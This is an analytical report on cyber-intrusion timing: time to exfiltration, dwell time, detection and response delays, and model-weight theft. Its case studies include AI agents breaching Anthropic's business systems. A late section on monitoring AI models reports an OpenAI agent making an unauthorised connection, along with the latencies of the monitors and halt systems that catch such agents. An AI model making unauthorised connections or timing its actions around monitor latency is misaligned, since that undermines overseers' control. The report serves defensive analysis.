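*How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) contains a different mistake. Breakout time ends when an intruder reaches a second machine, but the article describes CrowdStrike's 29-minute average as the time until intruders leave, "having stolen or destroyed data". A reader who relied on that definition would wrongly conclude that the average theft is over in half an hour, when Unit 42's median is two days.

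Palo Alto Networks also writes that exfiltration speeds for the fastest attacks "quadrupled". 285 minutes divided by 72 is almost four, but a change in only a few cases could have produced that result. If 100 thefts from each year were ranked from fastest to slowest, the 19th in 2024 would have taken less than an hour and the 25th would have taken 285 minutes. In 2025, the 25th would have taken 72 minutes. The number of thefts completed within 72 minutes therefore rose by at most about six in every hundred, from 19 or more to 25. Things did get worse for defenders at the fast end, but the change is weak evidence about the ordinary case.

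The figures share some weaknesses with dwell time. Clients called Unit 42 when an incident had become too much for their own security staff, and the firm says its caseload leans towards larger organisations with more mature security. Unit 42 also emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends. It doesn't give the number of cases behind the timings, which must be smaller than 750 if some intruders stole nothing. It labels the speeds by calendar year, but its cases end in September 2025, so the 2025 figure covers nine months at most.

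Mistakes about when the intruder first gained access distort short intervals more than long ones. Investigators who miss the first day of a 14-day intrusion record 13 days, but those who miss the first day of a 25-hour theft record one hour and place it among the fastest cases. This mistake is easy to make when the intruder used a stolen password, because the first login may look like an employee's.

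Unit 42 has also simulated an AI-assisted attack and got data out in 25 minutes. The report puts this result directly before its timings from real attacks, but the simulation shows only that such a speed is possible in the network tested, not how often criminals reach it. Real intruders had already been faster, if CrowdStrike's example of data leaving after four minutes is correct.

### Whether AI made the thefts faster

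Palo Alto Networks attributes much of the acceleration to AI and treats the fall from 285 minutes to 72 as a measure of its effect. Its investigators did find signs of AI use. In one ransomware case, they recovered scripts with unusually thorough comments and many templated variants, suggesting that a language model had helped write them. In an extortion case, the criminals' replies were so consistent in tone and timing that the negotiators suspected AI. Another thief, who had stolen data with no plan for getting paid, recorded a video threat from bed while visibly drunk, reading an AI-written script word for word.

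The last two examples concern what criminals did after they had the data, so they can't explain a faster theft. The ransomware scripts are more relevant because they helped the intruders move between machines. But Palo Alto Networks doesn't compare the times of intruders who used AI with those who didn't, which would be needed to show that AI made theft faster. It describes attackers as "still early" in adopting AI and acknowledges that they do much of their AI work on their own machines, where investigators can't observe it.

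Intruders' use of stolen logins is another good explanation for the speed. Unit 42 traced 65% of initial access to techniques that target identities, such as stealing passwords. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, told Palmer that for the past 18 months intruders had been "logging in rather than hacking in". Someone with an employee's password to an online service can begin downloading customer records at once, without exploring a network or breaking into a second machine.

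Data from such services was relevant to 23% of Unit 42's cases in 2025, up from 18% in 2024 and 6% in 2022. In one investigation, the intruders used access tokens from a compromised sales tool to enter Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records, and their activity looked like the tool's normal traffic. The five-point increase from 2024 to 2025 is close to the shift of at most six cases in a hundred that would explain the new 72-minute mark. Not all of those cases were fast thefts, but a modest change in where victims keep their data could account for a good part of the acceleration without any AI.

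Some intruders may also have had less to do before stealing files, because those who only threaten a leak don't have to prepare an attack on the victim's backups. Encryption appeared in 78% of Unit 42's extortion cases in 2025, down from 92% the year before.

The average breakout time reported by CrowdStrike was falling before AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions) became common among intruders. It was 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. It fell by about a quarter in both 2023 and 2024, and by 40% in 2025. That larger fall is consistent with AI having begun to help intruders, but also with more of them logging in with valid credentials.

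The best evidence against the idea that AI has made intruders faster comes from Sophos. In its cases from the year to October 2025, intruders went after Active Directory 70% faster than the year before, but Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker. That was a deepfake video sent over social media, which the victim reported promptly and which never led to an investigation.

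"Verified" is a demanding standard, though. Sophos considers it nearly impossible to prove that AI wrote a phishing email, and a script that an intruder improved with a chatbot on their own computer would be just as hard to identify. Its finding is strong evidence that AI was not running whole intrusions against its clients in that period, but much weaker evidence that intruders weren't using AI to save time.

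### What changed in 2026

Reports from the second half of 2026 cover a later period and make the sceptical position harder to defend. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* covers July 2025 to June 2026. In *Microsoft*, an article about the report, Coker (2026) writes that Microsoft found AI has helped attackers cut the time needed to find passwords, move between machines and exfiltrate data "from days to minutes". Microsoft doesn't consider any of these methods new. It expects AI agents to increase the pressure, and cites JadePuffer, a campaign researchers identified in July 2026, as a sign that attackers are starting to let AI run attacks on its own.

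It is hard to know how reliable the "days to minutes" claim is. Microsoft (2026) applies almost the same words in its opening statement to the whole "security cycle", which includes defenders finding and fixing weaknesses. Neither that statement nor Coker's article gives a median, a number of cases or a comparison with intruders who worked without AI. Unit 42's less dramatic figures are more useful for estimating how long a theft takes.

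In an interview reported in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), Meyers of CrowdStrike said the firm had tracked about 26 adversaries using AI agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before that. In one intrusion, an agent working for a group that CrowdStrike calls VAULT PANDA issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. A person could keep up that pace only with scripts prepared in advance, but Meyers said his team watched the agent learn as it went.

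That is direct evidence of AI being used inside a victim's network, which the cases from 2025 mostly lacked. Meyers spoke of entire intrusions finished in minutes, but in the interview he didn't say whether or when data left the network in the VAULT PANDA case. He was speaking at CrowdStrike's own conference, to a paid media partner of the event.

All these firms sell protection against fast attacks, so they have a reason to describe attacks as fast. Sophos has the same reason, yet in early 2026 it was telling customers that it had found no evidence of a major AI-driven transformation in how attackers behave. Its later *AI Security 2026 Report*, which draws partly on its own investigations, lists as a key finding that AI is "compressing attack timelines, not inventing new attack types", and calls 2026 "the inflection point" (Sophos, 2026). Sophos had been the most doubtful of these firms,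 so its finding counts for more than another warning from a firm that had believed this all along.

So AI probably makes some intrusions faster now, but agents that became common in mid-2026 can't explain why thefts were faster in 2025 than in 2024. Stolen logins and online services are the better-supported explanation for that change, though AI may have contributed. The newer evidence suggests that the 72-minute figure for the fastest quarter is already out of date. If AI is also speeding up ordinary thefts, Unit 42's two-day median should fall in its next set of cases.

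### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup only months old, entered the systems of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found ways into the company's sales, personnel and IT systems through flaws in other suppliers' business software. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

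Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but said the startup had never reached customers' conversations with Claude, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. This is the breached company's own account, but Cathedral's list of what it saw does not contradict it.

In Chowdhary's account, the 12 hours are the time the agents took to find a way in. Time to exfiltration starts roughly when those hours end, and its length is unknown. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that the agents reached the data itself in under 12 hours. If that is right, they took less than 12 hours, and perhaps far less, to get from first access to the first file.

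Anthropic also says that Cathedral turned to the business software only after spending days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours don't seem to include those days. If the company is right, attackers who had failed for several days against better-defended systems got into the office systems in less than half a day with the same tools.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access "the same day". Its statement is unclear about whether this means the day of the first flag or the day of Cathedral's report. Either way, the agents had seen salary data before the cutoff.

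The two companies disagree about how much the episode matters. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the request of the *Washington Post*. According to a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Stamos thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem. He also thought that outside software was a hard problem for every company, but that Anthropic could have handled it better.

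### Why guarded weights may take longer to reach

Intruders can steal office files quickly because companies make those files easy to use. Hundreds of employees may need the same customer database, and the company connects it to calendars, chat programs and sales tools so that they can work with it from anywhere. An intruder who takes over an employee's account or one of the connected tools may be able to start downloading the data right away.

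Few employees need to copy a model's weights, so a developer can keep the weights on separate machines and give access to a small group. An intruder who starts in the sales system then has to find the weights, obtain the access of someone who may read them, and move the files to a machine that can send them out. In the hypothetical theft, these steps took up most of the 11 days before the first byte left. A thief of office files can often skip them, and such thefts probably account for most of the cases in which data began to leave less than an hour after entry.

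The extra steps also give the defender more chances to notice the intrusion before any weights leave. An intruder who knows this may slow down on purpose. The spies in Mandiant's BRICKSTORM cases were evidently not trying to finish within 72 minutes, as they went unnoticed for more than a year on average.

For these reasons, Unit 42's timings are a poor guide to the first stage of a weight theft, the time from first access to the first byte of the weights leaving. They are a much better guide to the theft of a developer's email or personnel records. Still, a developer can't assume that weeks will pass before its weights start to leave.

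One reason is that the separation may be weaker than the developer believes. Unit 42 examined more than 680,000 identities in its clients' cloud accounts and found that 99% of the users, roles and services had more permissions than they needed. With an old service account that can still read the storage server, or the login of an engineer who works with the weights every day, an intruder could skip most of the steps needed to reach the weights. Even access limited to the office systems can help an intruder, because staff messages may reveal who that engineer is and which machines to look for.

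AI may also shorten the search through well-guarded systems. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems during a joint test with US intelligence agencies (KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The Next Web (2026) quotes a more dramatic version, in which the model did this "not in weeks, but in hours", and notes that people disagree about how to read the result. This was only a test, and finding a weakness is not the same as extracting terabytes of files through it. But these networks are supposed to be much harder to enter than a sales database. If a model can find a way into them within hours, the days that Cathedral spent failing against Anthropic's own software may not reliably indicate how long a stronger attacker would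 need.

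## Whether detection comes before or after the data has gone

Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 was 14 days, and Unit 42's median time to exfiltration was two days. The difference between these medians doesn't establish that the typical victim finds out 12 days after the data has gone, although that may be true. The two firms counted different clients' intrusions, and Mandiant's median isn't limited to intrusions in which someone stole data. Even if both medians came from the same cases, they wouldn't show which event came first in each one.

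Suppose three companies suffer these intrusions.

| Intrusion | Data leaves | Victim learns of the intrusion | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 2 | Day 1 | Detection |
| B | Day 1 | Day 100 | Theft |
| C | Day 20 | Day 14 | Detection |

The median time to exfiltration is two days and the median dwell time is 14 days, yet detection came before the theft in two of the three cases. Companies A and C still lost data because they were too slow to shut the intruder out. To find the typical order of events, a researcher has to calculate the gap between theft and detection in each case, then take the median of those gaps. Here detection came one day before the theft, 99 days after it and six days before it, so the median is one day before.

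Even with more cases, the two medians would not show how often theft comes before detection. In 101 intrusions with a median of 2 days to data theft and 14 days to detection, theft could come first in all of them or in only one. It would come first in only one if 50 victims detected the intruder on day 1 and lost data on day 2, another 50 detected the intruder on day 14 and lost data on day 20, and the last lost data on day 2 and detected the intruder on day 14. This example is contrived, since 100 companies would have to find an intruder and still fail to protect their data, but the medians don't rule it out.

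### Times measured within the same case

Sophos directly reports the time between exfiltration and detection. In its latest study, exfiltration came 78.83 hours after the start of the attack and 1.87 hours before detection. The corresponding figures for 2024, from Sophos' *It takes two* (2025), are 72.98 hours and 2.7 hours. Sophos described the 2024 figures as medians in its press release, and the newer ones are probably medians too.

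The drop from 2.7 to 1.87 hours is weak evidence that victims got faster at detection, because the 2024 figure covers only ransomware, data theft and data extortion, while the newer one covers all types of attack. Over the same period, the time from an intruder's attempt on Active Directory to detection rose by 16%.

In the 2024 cases with a theft, the paired gap shows that victims usually detected the intruder after the data had gone. Comparing the unpaired medians would wrongly suggest that detection usually came a day before the theft, because the median dwell time was two days and the median time to exfiltration was just over three. The two-day median covers all 413 cases, and Sophos confirmed exfiltration in only 27% of them. Many of the rest probably ended quickly with nothing stolen, which would pull the median dwell time down.

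If 1.87 hours is the median gap, data left first in at least half of the cases that Sophos could time. Detection may have come first in some of the others, since Sophos keeps negative values in similar measures. *It's Oh So Quiet (?)* (Shier and Gunn, 2024), the firm's study of its 2023 cases, mentions an earlier intrusion in which the attack on Active Directory was dated 208 days before the apparent start of the intrusion, because it had left the oldest traces. Neither annual report gives the share of thefts in which detection came first. An outside researcher may be able to calculate it from the case data for 2022 to 2025 that Sophos has put on GitHub (Sophos, *アクティブアドバーサリーレポート:数は力なり*, 2026).

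It also matters that Sophos doesn't specify whether it times the start or the end of a transfer, because the choice can change the measured gap between theft and encryption. In one case in Sophos's *The song remains the same* (2023), criminals using the Cuba ransomware broke into an American company that Sophos calls Blue. They began sending data out about an hour before they encrypted the company's files, and the transfer took about an hour. The theft therefore came about an hour before encryption if timed from the first byte sent, but at about the same time as encryption if timed from the last.

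If Sophos counts from the first byte, its gap is the detection latency. A victim who took 1.87 hours to notice a one-hour transfer like the one at Blue would then be about 50 minutes too late to save any of the data. If Sophos counts from the last byte, detection latency is the published gap plus the transfer time, and the typical victim didn't notice the theft until the transfer was over.

### Attacks stopped before any theft

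If a victim stops an intruder before any data leaves, there is no time of exfiltration, so the case can't be included in measurements of the gap. Sophos pairs Blue with a second American company, Red, where intruders also tried to use Cuba ransomware in 2023. Red was already a client of Sophos's monitoring service. In the first hour, the antivirus software stopped two malicious files. In the second hour, the intruders ran three more files and tried to contact a server known to be linked to Cuba, and the monitoring system opened a case. About three hours in, an analyst had isolated two suspicious machines and was contacting the client. The intruders took no data, and Red was working normally within two days.

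Sophos sells the service that saved Red and chose which two companies to compare, so the pair can't show how often monitoring works. The comparison does show that the median gap could include only cases like Blue's, and so leaves out cases like Red's, where detection plainly came before theft.

Suppose 60 of every 100 intrusions end as Red's did, and the other 40 end in a theft that the victim notices two hours later. The published gap would be two hours from theft to detection, even though most victims found the intruder in time. If defenders improved so much that only 10 of every 100 intrusions ended in theft, the gap could stay the same.

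It's hard to tell how many cases drop out in this way. Sophos found confirmed or possible exfiltration in 36% of its 2024 cases, and in some of the other 64%, defenders surely caught the intruder before any data was taken. Faster detection often cuts ransomware attacks short, and Sophos then classifies them as network breaches. Shier and Gunn traced five of the 29 network breaches in the 2023 caseload to known ransomware groups.

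But in many cases without a confirmed theft, investigators lacked the evidence to tell. Logs were missing in 47% of Sophos's 2024 cases. For ransomware in 2023, Shier and Gunn report confirmed exfiltration in 44% of cases, signs of it in another 18%, and too little evidence to decide in 30%. Investigators could therefore rule out theft in at most 8%. All of those clients had called Sophos in to investigate, so the share of attacks stopped before data was taken was probably higher among monitored companies.

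### What ransomware victims remember

A survey can include companies that stopped an attack themselves and never called an investigator. In May 2026 ExtraHop (2026), which sells network monitoring, and the polling company Censuswide surveyed 1,803 senior security and IT managers in seven countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. ExtraHop asked at what stage they had recognised that ransomware attackers were targeting them.

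| Stage of the attack at recognition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 12.4% |
| Initial access | 20.7% |
| Spreading to other machines or gaining permissions | 16.5% |
| Exfiltration | 14.3% |
| Encryption | 20.9% |
| Ransom demand | 14.2% |

The respondents split almost evenly. Half recognised the attack before the exfiltration stage, and half during it or later.

ExtraHop goes further in the headline of its press release, claiming that nearly half of ransomware victims "suffer data theft before detection" (ExtraHop (2026)). That figure includes the 14% who noticed during exfiltration, some of whom may have stopped it partway, and is right only if the 35% who noticed at encryption or later had all lost data. In its latest study, Sophos could confirm exfiltration in only half of its ransomware cases. Missing firewall logs probably make Sophos's share too low, so the headline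 may not be far wrong, but ExtraHop's survey doesn't establish that nearly half of victims lost data before detection.

The 14% are also the closest thing to a count of thefts interrupted midway, though ExtraHop doesn't report how many of those respondents managed to cut the connection. Sophos describes ransomware attacks in which defenders limited the damage by preventing encryption, but only after the attackers had taken data. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), Sophos' survey of 2,158 victims, treats stopping an attack before encryption as the measure that matters most, but that is the wrong measure for a company that mainly fears theft.

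The answers ExtraHop collected rely on managers' memories, and managers may remember their own performance as better than it was. The organisations averaged 3.5 ransomware incidents in the previous year, and it isn't clear which one each manager had in mind. A manager who reported recognising an attack during reconnaissance may be describing intruders who never got in.

Recognising an attack early didn't necessarily prevent a ransom payment. In the same survey, 83.5% of respondents said their organisation had paid a ransom. If the two percentages refer to the same people, at least a third of them had recognised an attack before the exfiltration stage and worked for an organisation that paid. Some of these organisations may have paid over a different incident, but others may have seen the intruder early and failed to stop the attack.

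A year earlier, just under a third of ExtraHop's respondents noticed the intrusion at the exfiltration stage or later. ExtraHop interprets the rise to 49% as a sign that detection has become slower. It also reports that mean dwell time rose from 2 to 2.4 weeks. But about half of the respondents put theirs at three days or less, which is consistent with Sophos's median of three days. A few very long intrusions may have raised the mean, and the new sample of managers may differ from the last one, so these figures are poor evidence that the typical victim became slower to detect intruders.

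The survey is more useful as a check on Sophos's gap. Its percentages are rough, but it includes attacks that ended before any theft, and those seem to be common.

### Whose schedule sets the gap

A two-hour gap between exfiltration and detection is not necessarily reassuring, because victims may often notice only the encryption that follows the theft. In the 2023 ransomware cases with a confirmed theft, Shier and Gunn found a median of 3.76 days from the start of the attack to the launch of the ransomware, and a median of 0.6 days, or about 14 hours, from exfiltration to launch. With that timing, a victim who noticed nothing until files stopped opening would have a gap of about 14 hours, regardless of its monitoring. If the criminals had launched the ransomware an hour after the theft, the same victim would have appeared to detect the attack much faster.

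Sophos's dwell times for 2024 fit this explanation. Among clients without monitoring, the median was four days for ransomware and 11.5 days for other intrusions. Among monitored companies, it was three days for ransomware and one day for other intrusions. Monitoring greatly shortened the dwell time of intrusions that attackers don't reveal, but made little difference for ransomware. Sophos suggests that ransomware attacks take a similar time everywhere because some steps, such as copying the data out, are hard to speed up. Selection may also contribute, since an attack that the monitoring team stops early never gets counted as ransomware.

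In its latest study, Sophos found that intruders launched 88% of ransomware and carried out 79% of exfiltration outside business hours, which it defines as 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday. About 70% of the week falls outside those hours, so intruders who ignored the time of day would still do about 70% of their stealing then. Still, most thefts happened when few employees were at work. For half of the victims to notice within two hours, someone or something must have been watching after hours, or the encryption must have been hard to miss. Most of the cases came from monitored clients, and Sophos doesn't separately report their gap between theft and detection. That gap is likely to be longer at a company whose alerts wait until morning.

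Victims have much less to notice when intruders steal data without encrypting anything. Sophos pointed out in its 2023 study that encryption puts a heavy load on a system, unlike copying files. Cases of extortion without encryption more often lasted longer than five days. Many victims in the study didn't monitor outbound traffic, and intruders took large quantities of data unnoticed. Shier and Gunn blame a poor understanding of normal traffic. They suggest, for example, that a company with no business relationship with the cloud storage service MEGA should investigate any traffic to it.

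In the latest study, Sophos couldn't attribute 84% of its data exfiltration cases to a known group. Investigators often found that the intruders had entered quietly, taken data and left without contacting the victim. Sophos acknowledges that an intruder who uses valid credentials and sends data over expected channels may go undetected unless they contact the victim. The published median leaves out these undiscovered thefts, which may have the longest gaps between theft and detection.

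Sophos's gap therefore leaves out two large groups: victims who stopped the intruder before any theft, and victims who still don't know about the theft. Including the first group would move the median towards detection before theft, and including the second would move it the other way. For ransomware the second group should be small, because criminals who want a ransom have to make themselves known. In Sophos's latest study, almost half of the ransomware victims with a confirmed theft had their data leaked publicly within 19.5 days.

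### The alert at the British Library

Whether detection comes before data theft can also depend on what counts as detection. The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) describes how staff investigated an alert and closed it, and attackers took the data two days later.

The earliest trace of an intruder on the Library's network dates from 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October 2023. Three minutes later the intruder began to move around the network. At 00:21 the monitoring system automatically blocked the suspicious activity, and at 01:15 the IT security manager received an alert. The manager extended the block, ran a vulnerability scan that found nothing, and watched the activity log, which showed no repeat. From 07:00 the infrastructure team examined the logs in more detail and saw nothing obviously malicious. Later that day they unblocked the account after resetting its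 password.

At 01:30 on Saturday 28 October, 440 gigabytes of data left the Library. Nobody there noticed until 07:35, when a member of the technology team couldn't get into the network. The intruders, a ransomware group called Rhysida, encrypted or destroyed much of the Library's server estate. Jisc, which provides the Library's internet access, identified the transfer only after the Library contacted it about the attack.

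The alert on Thursday came 48 hours before the theft, but Library staff concluded that nothing malicious had happened. They recognised the intrusion six hours after the theft. Dwell time runs until staff learn of an intrusion, so the alert doesn't count as detection here. The data was therefore stolen before the intruder was detected, and dwell time was at least 56 hours.

The Library's monitoring blocked the intruder within an hour of the first known trace, which is better than many companies manage, but the investigation that followed stopped too soon. The Library now believes that the intruder was scouting the network for the main attack. It recommends an in-depth security review after even the smallest sign of an intrusion, because it says intruders who have been inside once can easily arrange another way back.

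Resetting one password doesn't remove such a way back in. The server where investigators found the first unauthorised access also lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. According to the *Statement on British Library’s 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked this protection.

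The advice to review every small sign thoroughly is sensible, but many alerts are false, and a company that fully reviewed every alert would soon run out of investigators. ExtraHop's respondents said that false positives from AI-generated alerts slowed their investigations nearly 30% of the time. The Library's alert was a better candidate for full review than most, though, because its own system had blocked the activity as suspicious.

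The Library had other chances to notice the intruders before the transfer. They copied whole sections of the drives used by the finance, technology and personnel departments. They searched the network for files and folders whose names included words such as "passport" or "confidential". They also used the Library's own administration tools to make backup copies of 22 databases. Most of this probably happened in the two days after the alert, but the Library's monitoring tools didn't cover all of its old and complicated network.

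The Library gives only one time for the transfer, so it isn't clear whether 01:30 was the start or the end. If it was the start, the transfer would have had to average less than about 72 gigabytes an hour to still be running at 07:35, when someone first noticed a problem. Blue's intruders took 75 gigabytes in about an hour. At that speed, the Library's transfer would have finished roughly a quarter of an hour before 07:35. The total is also uncertain, because the Library puts the copied files at about 600 gigabytes but equates them with the 440 gigabytes that Jisc saw. The intruders may have compressed the files before sending them, or some of the data may have left in a transfer that nobody spotted.

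Investigators who time an attack must decide what counts as detection. At Blue, security software raised alerts on the first day, and administrators spent two weeks blocking malicious files and tracing at least one compromised account before the theft. Yet in Sophos' *38% of “Fast” Ransomware Attacks in Report Occurred within 5 Days* (2023), a company executive says Blue didn't spot the attack until after the data had gone. If Sophos uses that standard in all its statistics, some of the thefts it records as preceding detection happened when staff already knew something was wrong. Better monitoring would do little for such companies unless someone also followed up the alerts.

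### Ransomware and espionage

When ransomware criminals take data, the victim usually recognises the intrusion after the data has begun to leave, typically within a few hours and often because of what the criminals do next. Across all ransomware attacks, including those that defenders stop early, detection may come before theft about as often as after it. That estimate is based mainly on what ExtraHop's respondents remember, so it could easily be wrong by a wide margin.

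Sophos doesn't report a comparable gap for espionage, and Mandiant doesn't pair its median espionage dwell time of 122 days with the dates on which data left. Concluding from the 122 days alone that theft nearly always comes before detection would repeat the mistake of comparing unpaired medians. That conclusion is still more plausible for espionage than for ransomware, because a spy who has been inside for four months has usually had time to take something and does nothing as noticeable as encrypting files. The BRICKSTORM spies downloaded source code before anyone discovered them, but Mandiant's caseload leaves out many of the spies whom companies catch early.

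Spies also tend to steal more than once, so detection can come after one theft and before another. Suppose a spy copies an AI developer's emails in the first week and its source code in the second month, and the developer discovers the intrusion in the fourth month, a day before the spy planned to send out the model's weights. The emails and code have already been stolen, but the developer can still protect the weights if it shuts the spy out within the day.

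## The delays between the first byte leaving and the connection being cut

Detecting data theft from network traffic and stopping it takes seven steps. Equipment records the traffic, software groups the records into time windows and delivers them to the company's log analysis system, and a detector scores them. If the score is high enough, a person reviews the alert, someone decides to act, and a machine carries out the decision. Detection latency covers everything up to the end of the review, and response delay covers the last two steps.

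### From the first packet to a usable record

*Flow log records*, a page of Amazon Web Services documentation, gives times for the first three steps. A flow log is a list of connections. Each record covers the traffic between one pair of addresses and ports over one protocol, and gives the number of bytes and the times of the first and last packets, but not the data itself. A detector that works from flow logs can determine that 30 gigabytes went to an unfamiliar address, but not whether they were model weights or a video archive.

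The times recorded in AWS's network traffic logs can be up to 60 seconds later than the packets they describe. By default, AWS groups the traffic into windows of up to ten minutes. Customers can choose one-minute windows instead, which produce many more records. On servers that use AWS's Nitro hardware, the window never exceeds a minute. Once a window closes, delivery typically takes about five minutes to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's log service, or about ten minutes to S3, its file storage, but AWS warns that logs may arrive later.

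With a full ten-minute window, the record of a theft's first byte can reach the detector 15 minutes after that byte left, or 20 minutes if the company sends its logs to S3. At 200 gigabytes an hour, the invented company would have lost 50 or 67 gigabytes by then. One-minute windows reduce the delay to 6 or 11 minutes. Most of that is delivery time, so even shorter windows would hardly help.

These figures are for one kind of log on one provider's network. A company with its own firewall may be able to read its byte counters every few seconds and avoid the window and delivery delays.

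### Why a detector that judges ten-minute totals can't react in seconds

Suppose the detector raises an alert when a destination receives at least 20 gigabytes in one ten-minute window. The thief sends 33 gigabytes every ten minutes, so any full window of theft will trigger an alert. But the detector cannot check the total until the window closes and the record arrives. If the theft starts at 01:00, at the beginning of a window, the twentieth gigabyte leaves at 01:06 and the alert comes at 01:15.

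The delay also depends on when in the window the theft begins. A theft that starts at 01:04 reaches 20 gigabytes just as the window closes at 01:10, and the alert comes at 01:15, 11 minutes after the theft began. If the same theft starts a few seconds later, the first window records slightly less than 20 gigabytes. The next window closes at 01:20 and its record arrives at 01:25, so the theft runs for 21 minutes before the alert. A better scoring method can't remove this delay, because it would use the same late records.

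AWS also records each flow separately. A thief who spreads the files over 50 connections leaves 50 records of about 0.7 gigabytes per window, and the detector has to total them for each machine or destination before they can exceed a threshold of 20 gigabytes.

A detector with direct access to the counters could keep a running total and raise the alert at the twentieth gigabyte, six minutes into the theft. To react within seconds, it would also need a much lower threshold. The thief sends one gigabyte in 18 seconds, but many backups and software downloads transfer data just as fast. They are very hard to tell apart by size at that point, so a faster detector of this kind will usually raise more false alarms.

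### From the alert to the cut

Scoring takes a fraction of a second if the detector only compares a number with a threshold, but more careful scoring takes longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models for misbehaviour such as data theft. Simple classifiers check every token, or small unit of text, that a model produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that need much more computing power. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring first flagging the activity. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

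Human review is harder to time, though companies publish targets for it. For its *Penalty Notice* (2025) to the British outsourcing company Capita, the ICO looked up 16 firms that monitor alerts for clients. Their target times for responding to alerts of the second-highest priority ranged from 15 minutes to four hours, with a mean of just over an hour. Firms may miss these targets, and a response may only mean that an analyst has opened the alert.

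The decision to act can take as long as the review. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Many companies have no such limit. People can still be slow to stop something they have noticed. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a September 2026 incident in which OpenAI's monitoring detected an agent's unauthorised connection within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job.

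Enforcement also has a published time. Alongside *Managing frontier AI risk*, its safety statement of 18 November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping models in its research clusters. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do about it. It is also a time for stopping a model's output, whereas a company stopping a theft has to break a network connection that is carrying files.

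According to 日本時事新聞, a halt order doesn't take effect at once because the infrastructure keeps the result of an earlier permission check for a short time. Firewalls can have a similar problem. If a firewall checks a connection only when it opens, a transfer already under way may continue after an engineer has changed the rule.

The next table applies these figures to the invented theft. It assumes ten-minute windows, delivery in five minutes, one minute for scoring, and an analyst who opens the alert after an hour and recognises the theft immediately. The decision takes 30 minutes and enforcement 35 seconds.

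| Time | Step completed | Data gone (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | The first byte leaves | 0 |
| 01:10 | The first window closes | 33 |
| 01:15 | The record arrives | 50 |
| 01:16 | The detector raises an alert | 53 |
| 02:16 | The analyst recognises the theft | 253 |
| 02:46 | The team decides to cut the connection | 353 |
| 02:46:35 | The connection closes | 355 |

The thief gets 18% of the weights, and the company stops the transfer more than eight hours before it would have finished. People account for 90 of the 107 minutes between the first byte leaving and the connection being cut. One-minute windows would save only nine minutes, while cutting the connection automatically after the alert would save 90 and reduce the loss to 55 gigabytes. On a much faster connection, where the detection deadline can be minutes away, the first 16 minutes might already be too long.

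### How an unanswered alert decided the Capita case

Capita runs pension schemes and other services for hundreds of organisations. In March 2023 criminals stole nearly a terabyte of its data, including records on 6.6 million people. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) announced the penalty, which Capita agreed to pay without appealing. The penalty notice gives an unusually detailed timeline of the attack.

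| When (2023) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wed 22 March, 07:52 | An employee's laptop downloads a malicious file, probably from a website |
| 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert |
| About 08:50 | A second alert warns the security team about a missed response target |
| 12:21 | The intruder logs in to another machine with a domain administrator account, which has wide control over the network |
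| Fri 24 March, 18:07 | The security team isolates the laptop |
| Tue 28 March | Staff notice suspicious activity on three devices and take them offline |
| Wed 29 March, 09:22 | Capita declares a major incident |
| 17:26 | Data begins to leave |
| Thu 30 March | About 973 gigabytes leave |
| Fri 31 March, from 00:22 | The intruder deploys ransomware |

The automatic steps worked well. Eight minutes after the download, the security team had a plain-English alert that gave the laptop's address and the procedure to follow. Nobody isolated the laptop until 58 hours after the alert, although the target was one hour.

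Probably only the first four and a half of those 58 hours made much difference. Until 12:21 the intruder had only an ordinary account, and isolating one laptop would probably have ended the attack. The ICO concluded that a response within an hour, or within four at the latest, would on the balance of probabilities have prevented the theft. By Friday evening the intruder no longer needed the laptop. The procedure required analysts to find out how far an attack had spread, but the ICO couldn't establish whether anyone had checked the wider network.

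The delay in human review therefore decided the outcome, a week before any data left. That delay was not strictly part of detection latency, but an alert about outgoing data would have gone into the same queue.

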